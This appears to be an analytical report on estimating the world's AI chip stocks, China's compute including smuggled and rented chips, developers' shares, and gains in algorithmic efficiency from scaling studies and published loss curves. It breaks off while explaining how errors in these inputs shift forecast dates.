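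### How the Nvidia count compares with Nvidia's own

In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million H100s and H200s and 3 million Blackwells through October, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Huang's figures total 11.6 million H100-equivalents and Epoch AI's total 10.7 million, 8% less.

The match on the H100 and H200 is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI once found that its code was using higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended. Fixing the error pushed the count above Nvidia's figure, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, which brought the count almost back to where it had been. The Blackwell count, which was about 15% too low, is a fairer measure of the method's accuracy for a chipmaker that discloses as much as Nvidia does.

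Huang's slide gave 6 million Blackwells because Nvidia had begun counting the two dies in each chip separately. Anyone who read that figure as 6 million chips would get 19 million H100-equivalents.

### Google's TPUs

Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and until 2026 it kept them for its own data centres. But it buys them from Broadcom, which reports its revenue. In fiscal 2024 Broadcom took in $12.2 billion from AI chips and networking. Its executives said that 65% to 70% of such revenue came from custom AI chips, which implies $8 to $8.5 billion. Meta, the other main customer, disclosed spending about $1 billion with Broadcom, which leaves $7 to $7.5 billion for Google. For 2025, Epoch AI estimates that Google spent about $12 billion.

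TPUs have no published price, so Epoch AI adds up the cost of silicon, memory, packaging and other parts, then adds Broadcom's profit margin. A TPUv7 that costs $5,000 to make would cost Google $10,000 at a 50% margin and $14,300 at 65%. Epoch AI uses $12,000, while outside estimates run from $8,000 to $13,000. The mix of TPU models Google bought is a larger source of uncertainty. With $12 billion, Google could have bought 2.9 million of the cheaper TPUv6e or 1 million of the TPUv7, and Epoch AI's split between models relies heavily on conversations with people who know the industry.

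At Epoch AI's prices, $1 million buys about 190 H100-equivalents of TPUv7s, nearly three times as many as it buys of Nvidia's Blackwells. Converting Google's capital spending into chips at Nvidia's prices will therefore badly undercount Google's chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google holds about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total. TPUs make up almost 4 million of these, with an interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million.

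The method is getting harder to apply. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, which Epoch AI converts to 2 million H100-equivalents, double the previous quarter. But Broadcom has also started shipping OpenAI's first chip, as CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports, so its revenue is now a less reliable guide to how many TPUs it makes. Google and Broadcom have decided to sell TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic, which makes it harder to infer how many Google owns from the total number.

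### Counting from the ground

An estimator can also start from the buildings where the chips run. From satellite images and Amazon's statements, Epoch AI estimated that two data centres, in Indiana and Mississippi, held about 1.03 million of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips at the end of 2025. Amazon built the Indiana site for Anthropic, and probably the Mississippi one too. Epoch AI guessed that the two sites held 70% to 85% of Anthropic's Trainium 2 chips and that Anthropic used 60% to 90% of all Trainium 2 chips. Multiplying the midpoints puts 58% of all Trainium 2 chips at the two sites, which implies a total of 1.8 million. Epoch AI's simulation gave 1.9 million, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million. The figure it first published was 2.5 million.

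In February 2026 Amazon announced that it had "1.4 million chips landed". The first estimate was 1.8 times too high, and the later model was about a third too high. The error probably came from scaling up the counts at two sites, which held 74% of all Trainium 2 chips if those counts were right. A factory-based estimate was more accurate. A year earlier, Morgan Stanley had used packaging orders to forecast 1.1 million Trainium 2 chips for 2025, the same number that Epoch AI now assigns to that year.

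Satellite images show buildings and cooling equipment, and the estimator has to infer the chips. *Huawei Horinger*, Epoch AI's record of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, estimates from the cooling equipment that the computers draw 170 megawatts. Analysts judged that buildings were in operation from signs such as parked cars, water vapour above the cooling towers and coloured smears where fans were spinning. Assuming the chips are Huawei's, 170 megawatts is enough for 81,000 H100-equivalents. The same power would support about 206,000 if they were Blackwells, so knowing which chips are installed matters more than estimating the power precisely. Official documents help with dates, as when a local government notice recorded the completion of one more building in September 2026. Epoch AI allowed another three months for installing the servers.

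Epoch AI generally gives its data centre estimates an 80% interval of a factor of 1.5 in either direction. This is useful for a single data centre but not for the world total, because nobody has a list of all the sites. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology website, Epoch AI says its databases cover only 10% to 20% of global cluster performance. Estimating the world total from them means multiplying by between five and ten, so they provide little more than a minimum.

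Power use offers a rough check on the total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated that an earlier stock of 15 million H100-equivalents would draw over 10 gigawatts for the chips alone. Servers, cooling and other equipment roughly double that, so if data centres worldwide had much less than 20 gigawatts available for AI, either the sales estimate would be wrong or many of the chips would be idle.

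AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which worked from the supply chain, is a better comparison. It projected that the world stock would grow tenfold from March 2025 to reach 100 million H100-equivalents in December 2027, which implies 10 million in March 2025. Epoch AI's sales figures give somewhat under 7 million at the end of 2024 and 12 million by mid-2025, so about 9 million in March. The gap is around 10%, and Epoch AI's omission of smaller chip makers, which it thinks hold less than 10% of the total, could explain most of it. World totals are probably accurate to within a factor of 1.5, as long as the estimates being compared all count chips sold. Comparing an estimate of chips sold with one of chips running could by itself introduce an error that large.

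### China's stock

China's total is far less certain because some of its chips arrive illegally and its developers rent others abroad. ChinaTalk built an estimate for 2026 from four parts:

| Source of compute | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chips designed in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
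| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The range for the total runs from the sum of the four low ends to the sum of the four high ends. If the four errors are independent, the range is closer to 2.2 to 4.0 million.

Huawei makes most of the Chinese-designed compute, and estimates of its 2025 output differ widely. Converting them at the ratios above gives:

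| Estimate for 2025 | Ascend 910B | Ascend 910C | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 556,000 |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 530,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 392,000 |
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 in all | | 70,000 to 154,000 |

Bernstein and SemiAnalysis differ by 15% on the number of Huawei chips but by 40% on compute, because they assume different mixes of the 910B and the 910C, which provides more than twice the compute. Epoch AI suspects that the Commerce Department counted only chips made entirely within China, whereas Huawei had been importing dies made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, as well as memory. Huawei hasn't published an 8-bit speed for the 910C. Epoch AI assumes it is double the 16-bit speed, and if that is wrong, its estimate of Huawei's compute could fall by almost half.

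Estimates of Huawei's chip output based on its supply chain depend on which input the estimator thinks is scarce. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculated that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. Estimates based on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) are much lower. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's supply of usable HBM in 2026 at 73 times Huawei's, and Nvidia gets nearly three times as much compute from each gigabyte, so its output would be about 200 times Huawei's. In the last quarter of 2025 it was only 22 times Huawei's, according to Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of chip shipments. Imported memory probably explains most of the difference. If so, Huawei's output in 2026 depends on how much it had stockpiled.

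Estimates of chip smuggling rest on limited evidence. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s. Its model of smuggling in 2024 gave a median of 140,000 chips and a range of 17,500 to 780,000. ChinaTalk's simulation for 2025 had a median of 240,000 H100-equivalents, but a single case, American prosecutors' allegations about executives at the server maker Supermicro, raised it by 30% to 312,000.

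Epoch AI has the highest estimate of the total through 2025, at 660,000, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Publicly alleged cases add up to about 300,000, though courts have not tested most of them. Trade records offer some independent support. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At ordinary server prices, the gap of roughly $3 billion would buy about 85,000 H100s, or Blackwells equivalent to 170,000 H100s.

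Smuggling affects who has the chips but not the world total, because Nvidia has already recorded the revenue from them. The same is true of renting, so adding ChinaTalk's 2.8 million to a separate count of chips in Malaysian or American data centres will count some of them twice.

Much of the disagreement over China's total comes from what each estimate counts. Epoch AI says the smuggled chips in its estimate make up roughly a third of China's compute, which implies a total equivalent to about 2 million H100s. ChinaTalk's categories add up to 1.8 million without rented chips. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* gives a lower figure of 1.16 million, taken from the New York Times. That is close to the 1.36 million ChinaTalk gets for legal imports and Chinese-designed chips alone, so it may leave out smuggled chips as well as rented ones. A reader of ChinaTalk's article also pointed to a Chinese government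 speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 × 10^21 FLOP/s at the end of 2025. That equals 1.6 million H100s if officials counted 16-bit operations, or 0.8 million if they counted 8-bit ones.

The second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by Nick Corvino, estimates demand by adding up what China would need to train and run its models. It also arrives at roughly 2.8 million, which is mildly reassuring because the two writers compared notes only after finishing. But Corvino's largest category of model use rests on a guess that Chinese businesses use AI models through programming interfaces at about 40% of the American level, and ChinaTalk claims confidence only to within an order of magnitude.

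### Which developers use the chips

Five American cloud and internet companies own over 70% of the world's AI compute. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none and rent what they use, so ownership is a poor guide to who can train a large model. In 2026, xAI agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic.

OpenAI is the easiest developer to check because there are two separate ways to estimate its chip stock. It disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. An H100 in a server takes about 1,450 watts including its share of other equipment, and a Blackwell takes about 2,090. So 1.9 gigawatts would run 1.3 million H100-equivalents if every chip were an H100 and 2.3 million if every chip were a Blackwell. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that OpenAI's purchases followed Nvidia's sales mix and estimates 1.74 million, with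 a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The estimate would be just over 1 million if OpenAI's figure included cooling and other building loads, which Epoch AI thinks is unlikely.

The other way to estimate OpenAI's fleet is from its spending. OpenAI reportedly paid $16.3 billion for cloud computing in 2025, enough to rent an average of 930,000 H100-equivalents all year at $2 per hour each. Its fleet roughly quadrupled that year. If it grew at a constant percentage rate, the year-end fleet was 1.85 times the average, or 1.7 million. Epoch AI's more careful version of this calculation gives 1.64 million. The two methods differ more for the end of 2024, with 384,000 from power and 506,000 from spending. The power estimate is the better of the two, because converting a year's spending to the fleet on a single day depends on how quickly the fleet was growing.

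Estimates of Anthropic's compute agree less well. An OpenAI memo to investors put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own. But Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, which at OpenAI's prices would mean about 730,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.19 million relies mainly on the memo. The gap could arise because Anthropic bought more compute per dollar by using Amazon's and Google's cheaper chips, or because it added most of its capacity late in the year. OpenAI also had a reason to overstate or understate Anthropic's capacity, depending on what it wanted investors to conclude.

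Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these figures for December 2025:

| Developer | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

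SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because most of its chips were in two well-documented data centres in Memphis. Google DeepMind's interval is wide, even though Google's total is fairly well known, because outsiders can't see how the company divides its chips. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and the rest supports DeepMind and products such as recommendation systems.

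### From a developer's chips to a training run

A developer's chips also have to serve users and run experiments. Reported figures suggest that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between serving users and research and development. Half of $16.3 billion is about $8 billion, close to the $9 billion OpenAI had expected to spend on research compute.

There is less evidence on how much of the research half goes to final training runs. Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 OpenAI used most of its research compute for experiments and other work, and found the same pattern at other developers. If OpenAI's ratio matched MiniMax's 12%, final runs took about 6% of all its compute in 2025, equivalent to 56,000 H100s running all year. At 40% of their BF16 peak, those chips would do 7 × 10^26 FLOP, near the middle of the range that the same ratio gave for OpenAI's research budget. Assigning OpenAI's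 whole year-end stock to one 90-day run would instead give 5.4 × 10^27 FLOP, nearly eight times the central estimate for all its final runs combined.

The share probably differs between companies and from year to year. Anthropic put most of its 2025 compute spending into research and training, while OpenAI was serving around a billion users. OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple the 2025 amount. A small change in how it divides that money would shift more compute than all its final training runs used in 2025.

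Reinforcement learning makes training even harder to separate from serving customers, because a model generating practice attempts uses chips much as a model answering customers does. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that developers publish a breakdown of their compute, perhaps every two weeks, and that outside auditors check it. Developers would count reinforcement learning attempts as internal use and report idle chips separately. In the paper's made-up example, 64% of compute goes to research that makes models more capable, 19% goes to customers and 7% sits idle. But the breakdown combines experiments and final training, so outsiders would still have to guess how much compute went into any one model.

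## Estimating gains in algorithmic efficiency

The last of the three inputs is algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers find better network designs, training procedures and training text. Researchers calculate it from a model's performance and compute because they can't count it directly, as they can chips or chip-hours. Errors in the performance or compute figures therefore carry over into the efficiency estimate.

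### Matching an old result with less compute

The standard method is to choose a level of performance, find the smallest training run that reached it at each date, and fit a line to the logarithms of those amounts. With made-up numbers:

| Year | Least compute that reached the target (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.0 × 10^22 |
| 2021 | 4.0 × 10^21 |
| 2022 | 1.3 × 10^21 |
| 2023 | 5.0 × 10^20 |

The best-fitting line falls by 0.44 orders of magnitude a year, so efficiency rose about 2.75-fold (10^0.44) each year and doubled about every eight months.

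Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, used this approach on image recognition, with the accuracy of AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012, as the target. They re-implemented popular open-source models and found that by 2019 matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. The rate depends heavily on the task. In translation, they found that a 2017 transformer (the network design behind nearly all current language models) matched a 2014 system with 61 times less compute, a gain of almost fourfold a year.

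The method only works for a level of performance that someone had already reached at the start of the period. Hernandez and Brown point out that AlexNet was a big advance, because earlier systems would have needed enormously more compute to match it. Nobody ran those systems at that scale, so the 44-fold figure leaves out this gain. Hernandez and Brown think the progress that first makes an ability possible is far larger than the later reductions in the compute needed.

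### Adding time to a scaling law

Developers of language models seldom go back and train a new model to an old standard, so there are few points to fit a line through. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, got around this by using models of every standard at once. They started from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues:

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. They then assumed that the worth of a parameter and the worth of a token each grow by a fixed percentage every year, and estimated the two percentages from the data. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so the two gains multiply. If a parameter's worth doubled every 24 months and a token's every 13 months, the worth of a FLOP would double every 1 / (1/24 + 1/13) = 8.4 months.

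"Algorithmic progress in language models" uses results for over 400 language models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard test sets, though only about 230 had all the information needed to fit its equation for efficiency gains. The paper compares around 90 versions of the equation by how well each predicts the performance of models left out of the fit. Its preferred version estimates that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a 2.7-fold gain per year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 6.4-fold.

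Pooling the ten best versions gives nearly the same median doubling time, 7.8 months, but the interval widens to between 1.5 and 17.6 months. A doubling time of 1.5 months would mean a 256-fold gain every year. The interval includes this rate even though it isn't credible, so the data do little to rule out very fast rates.

One reason is that 231 models is a small sample for this purpose. When Ho and colleagues refitted the equation without the transformers, the median barely moved, but the interval for the doubling time ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months. A negative doubling time means methods were getting worse. Another reason is that developers adopted better methods and larger training runs at the same time, so the fit can easily attribute the effect of one to the other. According to a later review, Whitfill (2025) argues that correcting for this could cut the estimated total gain by about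 a factor of ten.

The most quoted number from this research is a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, but it is an extrapolation of the annual rate. Small differences in the rate compound over nine years. A doubling time of 14.3 months gives a total gain of about 190-fold, while 4.5 months gives 17 million-fold. Ho and colleagues say they never observed a gain of even 10,000-fold in their data.

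### Trying to reproduce the gain in small experiments

If methods really became 22,000 times more efficient, it should be possible to find the innovations responsible. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for them by training small models with and without the main innovations of the period.

One study began by changing one component of a small transformer at a time, such as the optimiser (the rule for adjusting the parameters) or the way the network keeps track of word order. For each change, it measured how much compute the model needed to reach a fixed loss. Most changes reduced the compute by less than a factor of two. Multiplying all the separate savings gave 21.7, but a model with every improvement was only 7.9 times more efficient than the baseline, an LSTM (the leading type of language model before the transformer). Improvements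 overlap, so combining published claims about individual ones will exaggerate the total.

The team then included estimates from other research for mixture-of-experts designs (2 times), better data (3 times) and better ways of splitting text into tokens (1.6 times). This brought the total to about 76 times, still about 1/290 of 22,000.

Most of the missing gain appeared when they varied model size, training LSTMs and transformers with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy loss target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. The advantage grows because the transformer's loss falls more steeply as compute rises. If one design's loss falls in proportion to C^−0.08 and another's in proportion to C^−0.1, where C is compute, the weaker design needs compute proportional to C^1.25 to match the better one. The advantage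 therefore grows in proportion to C^0.25, so a hundredfold increase in compute makes it 3.2 times larger.

Extending their measured curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023, gives:

| Innovation | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 times |
| Balancing parameters and tokens as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended | 3.7 times |
| Everything else | 2.6 times |
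| Total | about 3,360 times |

The total is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000 and corresponds to efficiency gains of 2.1-fold a year instead of 2.8-fold. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, many small innovations and errors in their curves could explain the difference.

This is good evidence that most of the gain came from a few large changes whose value depends on scale, but much weaker evidence for the number itself. The largest model tested had 29 million parameters, and the calculation extrapolates its curve to far larger runs. The paper acknowledges that the result is sensitive to how steeply the LSTM's loss falls, and that researchers have spent far less effort tuning large LSTMs than large transformers. A well-tuned LSTM might reduce the 352 figure.

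### Gains that depend on scale and on the comparison

When an innovation helps more at larger scale, its measured gain keeps rising as developers build bigger models, even if nobody invents anything new. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency grows 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but their advantage over a dense transformer stays at a factor of two, so the growth rate on that comparison is zero. An annual rate therefore means little unless the reference method is named, and a rate measured against an obsolete design will overstate the gains a developer with modern methods can expect.

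AI companies probably use a more recent reference. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a natural way for a company to measure its progress. The company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. It uses the scaling curve for its 2025 methods to work out that they would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model. Its methods have therefore become 10^26 / (3 × 10^25) ≈ 3.3 times more efficient.

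Part of that gain exists only because the 2026 run was larger. To exclude that part, the company can train a smaller model using its 2026 methods and the 2025 amount of compute. If the old methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match the smaller model, the gain is a factor of 2.5. Davidson guesses that rumours of tenfold annual gains at leading companies come from the first calculation, and that the bias is small because the companies compare methods only a few months or a year apart.

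The better measure depends on the question a forecaster is asking. Someone who expects training runs to keep growing should include the efficiency gains that come with scale. Someone asking what would happen if chips ran short, or if AI systems improved their own algorithms on a fixed number of chips, should exclude those gains.

### Whether better data counts

The estimate by Ho and colleagues includes gains from better training text, because their equation doesn't separate these from gains due to better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues left data out of their total because the published estimates were too uncertain. Most web datasets they reviewed were within a factor of three of each other in efficiency, though the claimed gain for one newer dataset was tenfold.

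Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the gains from better data and better model recipes separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe and a public text collection, then trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss on a fixed text would have favoured training data that resembled it. Over the six years, better data was equivalent to using 12 times the compute, and better recipes to using 3.7 times. The two effects hardly interacted, so together they were equivalent to about 44 times the compute.

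| Estimate | Period | What it compares | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | Compute to match AlexNet | 1.7 times |
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Loss on three text collections | 2.7 times (1.8 to 6.4) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Small experiments, extended to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 2.1 times |
| Patel and Han, recipes and data | 2019–2025 | Easy benchmarks at 10^19 FLOP | 1.9 times |
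| Patel and Han, recipes only | 2019–2025 | Easy benchmarks at 10^19 FLOP | 1.2 times |

Over three years, an efficiency gain of 1.2-fold a year compounds to about 1.7-fold, while 2.7-fold a year compounds to about 20-fold, so the choice between them greatly changes a forecast.

Patel and Han doubt that their split holds for the largest models. A small model can learn from only a limited amount of text, so filtering out the poor material helps it a lot. A large model can use nearly all the available text, and a developer who filters aggressively has to repeat what remains many times, which gives worse results. Patel and Han also think recipe changes helped mainly by making large runs possible, since older recipes tend to become unstable or run out of memory as models grow. A test at 10^19 FLOP can't detect that benefit. At the scale of a leading company's run, the gain from recipes is probably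 more than 3.7 times and the gain from data less than 12 times.

### Why falling prices give faster rates

Estimates based on prices are usually much higher than any in the table. The cost of reaching some benchmark scores with a commercial model has fallen 16- to 26-fold in a year. These figures are useful to buyers of AI services, but they don't measure training efficiency.

Prices fall partly because of thinner profit margins and cheaper or better-suited chips, which may explain much of the price cut for Opus 4.5. Extra training also contributes. The 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 cost about the same to run on the same chips, so a comparison of price and performance would count all of Llama 3's improvement as a gain in efficiency, even though some of it came from a training run 7.5 times larger.

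In price comparisons, later developers are also matching performance that another company already reached at higher cost. A later developer can train on the stronger model's outputs or tune its own model for tests that have since become popular, and test questions leak into training data over time. These effects make an ability look cheaper to reach than it would be for the first company to reach it. Price per token also leaves out the number of tokens used to answer a question, which may be much higher for reasoning models.

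### Efficiency is what remains after dividing by compute

Every method above comes down to the same division:

efficiency gain = compute the older methods would have needed / compute actually used

The denominator, the compute actually used, is fairly well known for open models and for models that researchers train themselves. For a closed model it is one of the estimates discussed earlier, and any error in it changes the estimated efficiency gain by the same factor. Suppose that matching a closed model's performance with 2023 methods would have taken 3 × 10^27 FLOP. If the developer used 10^26 FLOP, its methods are 30 times more efficient than those of 2023. An outsider who overestimates the compute threefold, at 3 × 10^26 FLOP, will put the gain at only 10 times. Outsiders may have made this mistake about Anthropic before its disclosure of December 2026.

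The model's effective compute is 3 × 10^27 FLOP in either case, because the two errors cancel when the outsider multiplies the estimates. The errors cancel only if both estimates come from the same calculation, so a forecaster who takes the model's compute from Epoch AI and the efficiency gain from Ho and colleagues cannot assume that they will cancel.

Errors in compute estimates bias the efficiency growth rate only if they change over time. If an outsider overestimates a company's compute threefold every year, the estimated growth rate is still correct. If the error grows from nothing to threefold over two years, perhaps because the company stops publishing details, the outsider underestimates annual efficiency growth by a factor of the square root of 3, so a true fourfold gain a year would look like 2.3-fold. A single wrong estimate can also change the trend. In the made-up table at the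 start of this section, recording the 2023 run as 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP instead of 5 × 10^20 lowers the fitted rate from 2.75-fold to 2-fold a year.

Compute figures imputed from benchmark scores are useless here, because imputation already assumes how efficient the developer was.

### OpenAI's loss curve

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, which gave outsiders their first consistent record of a leading company's pretraining. OpenAI measured all the models on the same code from its own codebase. Raschka explains that the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities a model assigns to the tokens that actually come next in a text. A model that gives each of those tokens a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69.

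Cotra and Denain, with a colleague at METR, fitted two straight lines to the 13 models' losses. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times faster. In terms of probabilities, OpenAI's models went from getting about 2% better at predicting the next token each year to getting 17% better. The fitted line falls by about 0.12 between February and November 2026, more than it fell from 2022 to February 2026.

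The sevenfold ratio is less certain than the speed-up. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, METR's estimate ranges from four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend. The ratio is also sensitive to the earlier slope because that slope is so small. Even a slow decline in loss of 0.044 a year before the bend would reduce the ratio to 3.5.

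A change of tokenizer may have made the early slope look too flat. Don't Worry About the Vase raises the concern that OpenAI's chart doesn't correct for the new tokenizer introduced with GPT-4o. Suppose the old tokenizer splits a piece of code into 100 tokens and the new one into 90. A model that predicts the whole text equally well has the same total loss spread over fewer tokens, so its loss per token rises from 0.50 to 0.56. Without a correction, the chart would understate the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

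Toby Ord has also suggested that using code as the test text makes recent models look better, since developers now train them on more of it. Ivanov's tests on open models used code, web text and a mixture of other material, all written after the models' training data ended, and the choice of text made little difference.

### What the curve implies about efficiency

A loss curve plotted against time reflects both larger training runs and better methods. Separating the two effects requires knowing the compute used to train each model, and Raschka says he would love to see the same chart with training FLOP on the x-axis.

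GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, so the standard method can compare them, but the estimated efficiency gain depends on how much compute each used. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If pretraining GPT-5.2 took 5 × 10^24 FLOP, OpenAI's pretraining became about four times more efficient in that period. If it took 2 × 10^25, there was almost no gain. If it took 6.6 × 10^25, Epoch AI's estimate of the total for GPT-5, efficiency fell about threefold. That would be strange for a company with OpenAI's resources. More likely, much of GPT-5's compute went into reinforcement learning, Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 is too high, or the tokenizer change is hiding some progress.

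A fall in loss is also hard to convert into compute, because the answer depends on which scaling curve the estimator uses. The main difficulty is the irreducible loss, which no model could remove because text is partly unpredictable. On the simple curve of Kaplan and colleagues from 2020, which has no irreducible part, loss is proportional to C^−0.05, where C is compute, so a fall from 2.40 to 2.35 is equivalent to using 1.5 times the compute. Gundlach and colleagues subtract an irreducible loss of 1.9 for their text and find that the remainder falls in proportion to C^−0.093. On that curve, the remainder drops from 0.50 to 0.45, which is equivalent to using 3.1 times the compute. The two curves come from different texts, so neither is the right one for OpenAI's code, but an estimator who has to borrow a curve could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

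The acceleration in 2026 is still informative, because on both kinds of curve, steady growth in effective compute should reduce loss by slightly less each year. A sharply steeper fall therefore means that effective compute has been growing much faster, through larger runs, better methods or both. gw's explanation involves both, with OpenAI applying two years of stored-up research and then scaling up. If so, some of the 2026 speed-up is delayed progress from 2024 and 2025, and a forecaster should not extend the steep line for long.

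### Anthropic's curve and the gains that loss misses

Anthropic published its loss curve on 4 December 2026. Techkoll reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's. Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years when OpenAI's was nearly flat, which may explain part of the difference. The companies tested their models on different data, so comparing the two curves doesn't show which company is ahead or more efficient. Each curve is useful mainly for comparing a company's models with its earlier ones. Even so, Anthropic's curve suggests that OpenAI's sevenfold figure reflects its poor years as much as the pace of the whole industry.

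Neither curve covers reinforcement learning. Kaplan writes that pretraining loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning stage. According to Techkoll, he also reports that large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, with almost no change in loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. On Epoch AI's trend for the best models, 16.6 points a year, that gap is worth about 16 months of progress, which an efficiency estimate based on loss would miss.

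The recent acceleration also starts at different dates depending on whether progress is measured by loss or by capability scores. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. OpenAI's loss was almost flat at that point. When the loss began to fall steeply in 2026, neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's showed a matching change.

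Three METR researchers suggested an explanation in a short research note on 5 December, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ both in how well they predict the next token and in how well they use a long answer. Getting better at using long answers can raise benchmark scores without changing the loss, and both indices let models write as much as they need. The balance between these abilities has shifted from one OpenAI model to the next, so the index could rise steadily while the loss moves in steps. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and its notes get less review than its full reports.

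The best measurement of how much progress isn't reflected in loss is still Ivanov's finding that about half of the progress in open reasoning models continues at a fixed loss. It comes from an equation that uses base-model loss and release date to predict the index scores of 19 models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading closed models, whose developers may use a larger share of their compute for reinforcement learning.

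Estimators can express a gain from reinforcement learning as the amount of extra pretraining compute that would have produced the same scores. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg (2025) that moving from conventional to reasoning models was worth about a ten-fold increase in pretraining compute. If o1 used less than 10% extra compute, as Epoch AI assumes, this one change in method improved efficiency at least nine-fold within a few months. A forecaster who added this to a steady gain of 2.7-fold a year would need to decide whether it was a single jump or the start of a faster trend.

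The nine-fold figure is uncertain because it depends on the test. Reasoning training raised scores on hard mathematics and science questions far more than on tests of knowledge, and for some problems perhaps no realistic amount of extra pretraining would have had the same effect. Hernandez and Brown had the same difficulty with AlexNet, because older methods never reached its performance. Reasoning models also take much more compute to run, which a measure of training efficiency leaves out.

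Companies could narrow the uncertainty without revealing their methods. Davidson wants them to publish how well their new algorithms perform with the previous year's training compute, which would give outsiders a clean measure of efficiency gains in pretraining. For reinforcement learning, companies would also have to report benchmark scores at a fixed answer length and the compute they used for that stage.

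## How input errors change forecast dates

A compute-based forecast depends on estimates of how much effective compute an ability will take, how much the largest training run uses now, and how fast that amount is growing. A given error in the current figure shifts the forecast date by the same number of months however distant the target is, but an error in the growth rate shifts it more for distant targets.

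### Errors in level and errors in growth

Suppose effective compute grows g-fold a year and the estimate of today's level is off by a factor of k. The date then moves by the time that growth needs to cover a factor of k:

shift in years = log k / log g

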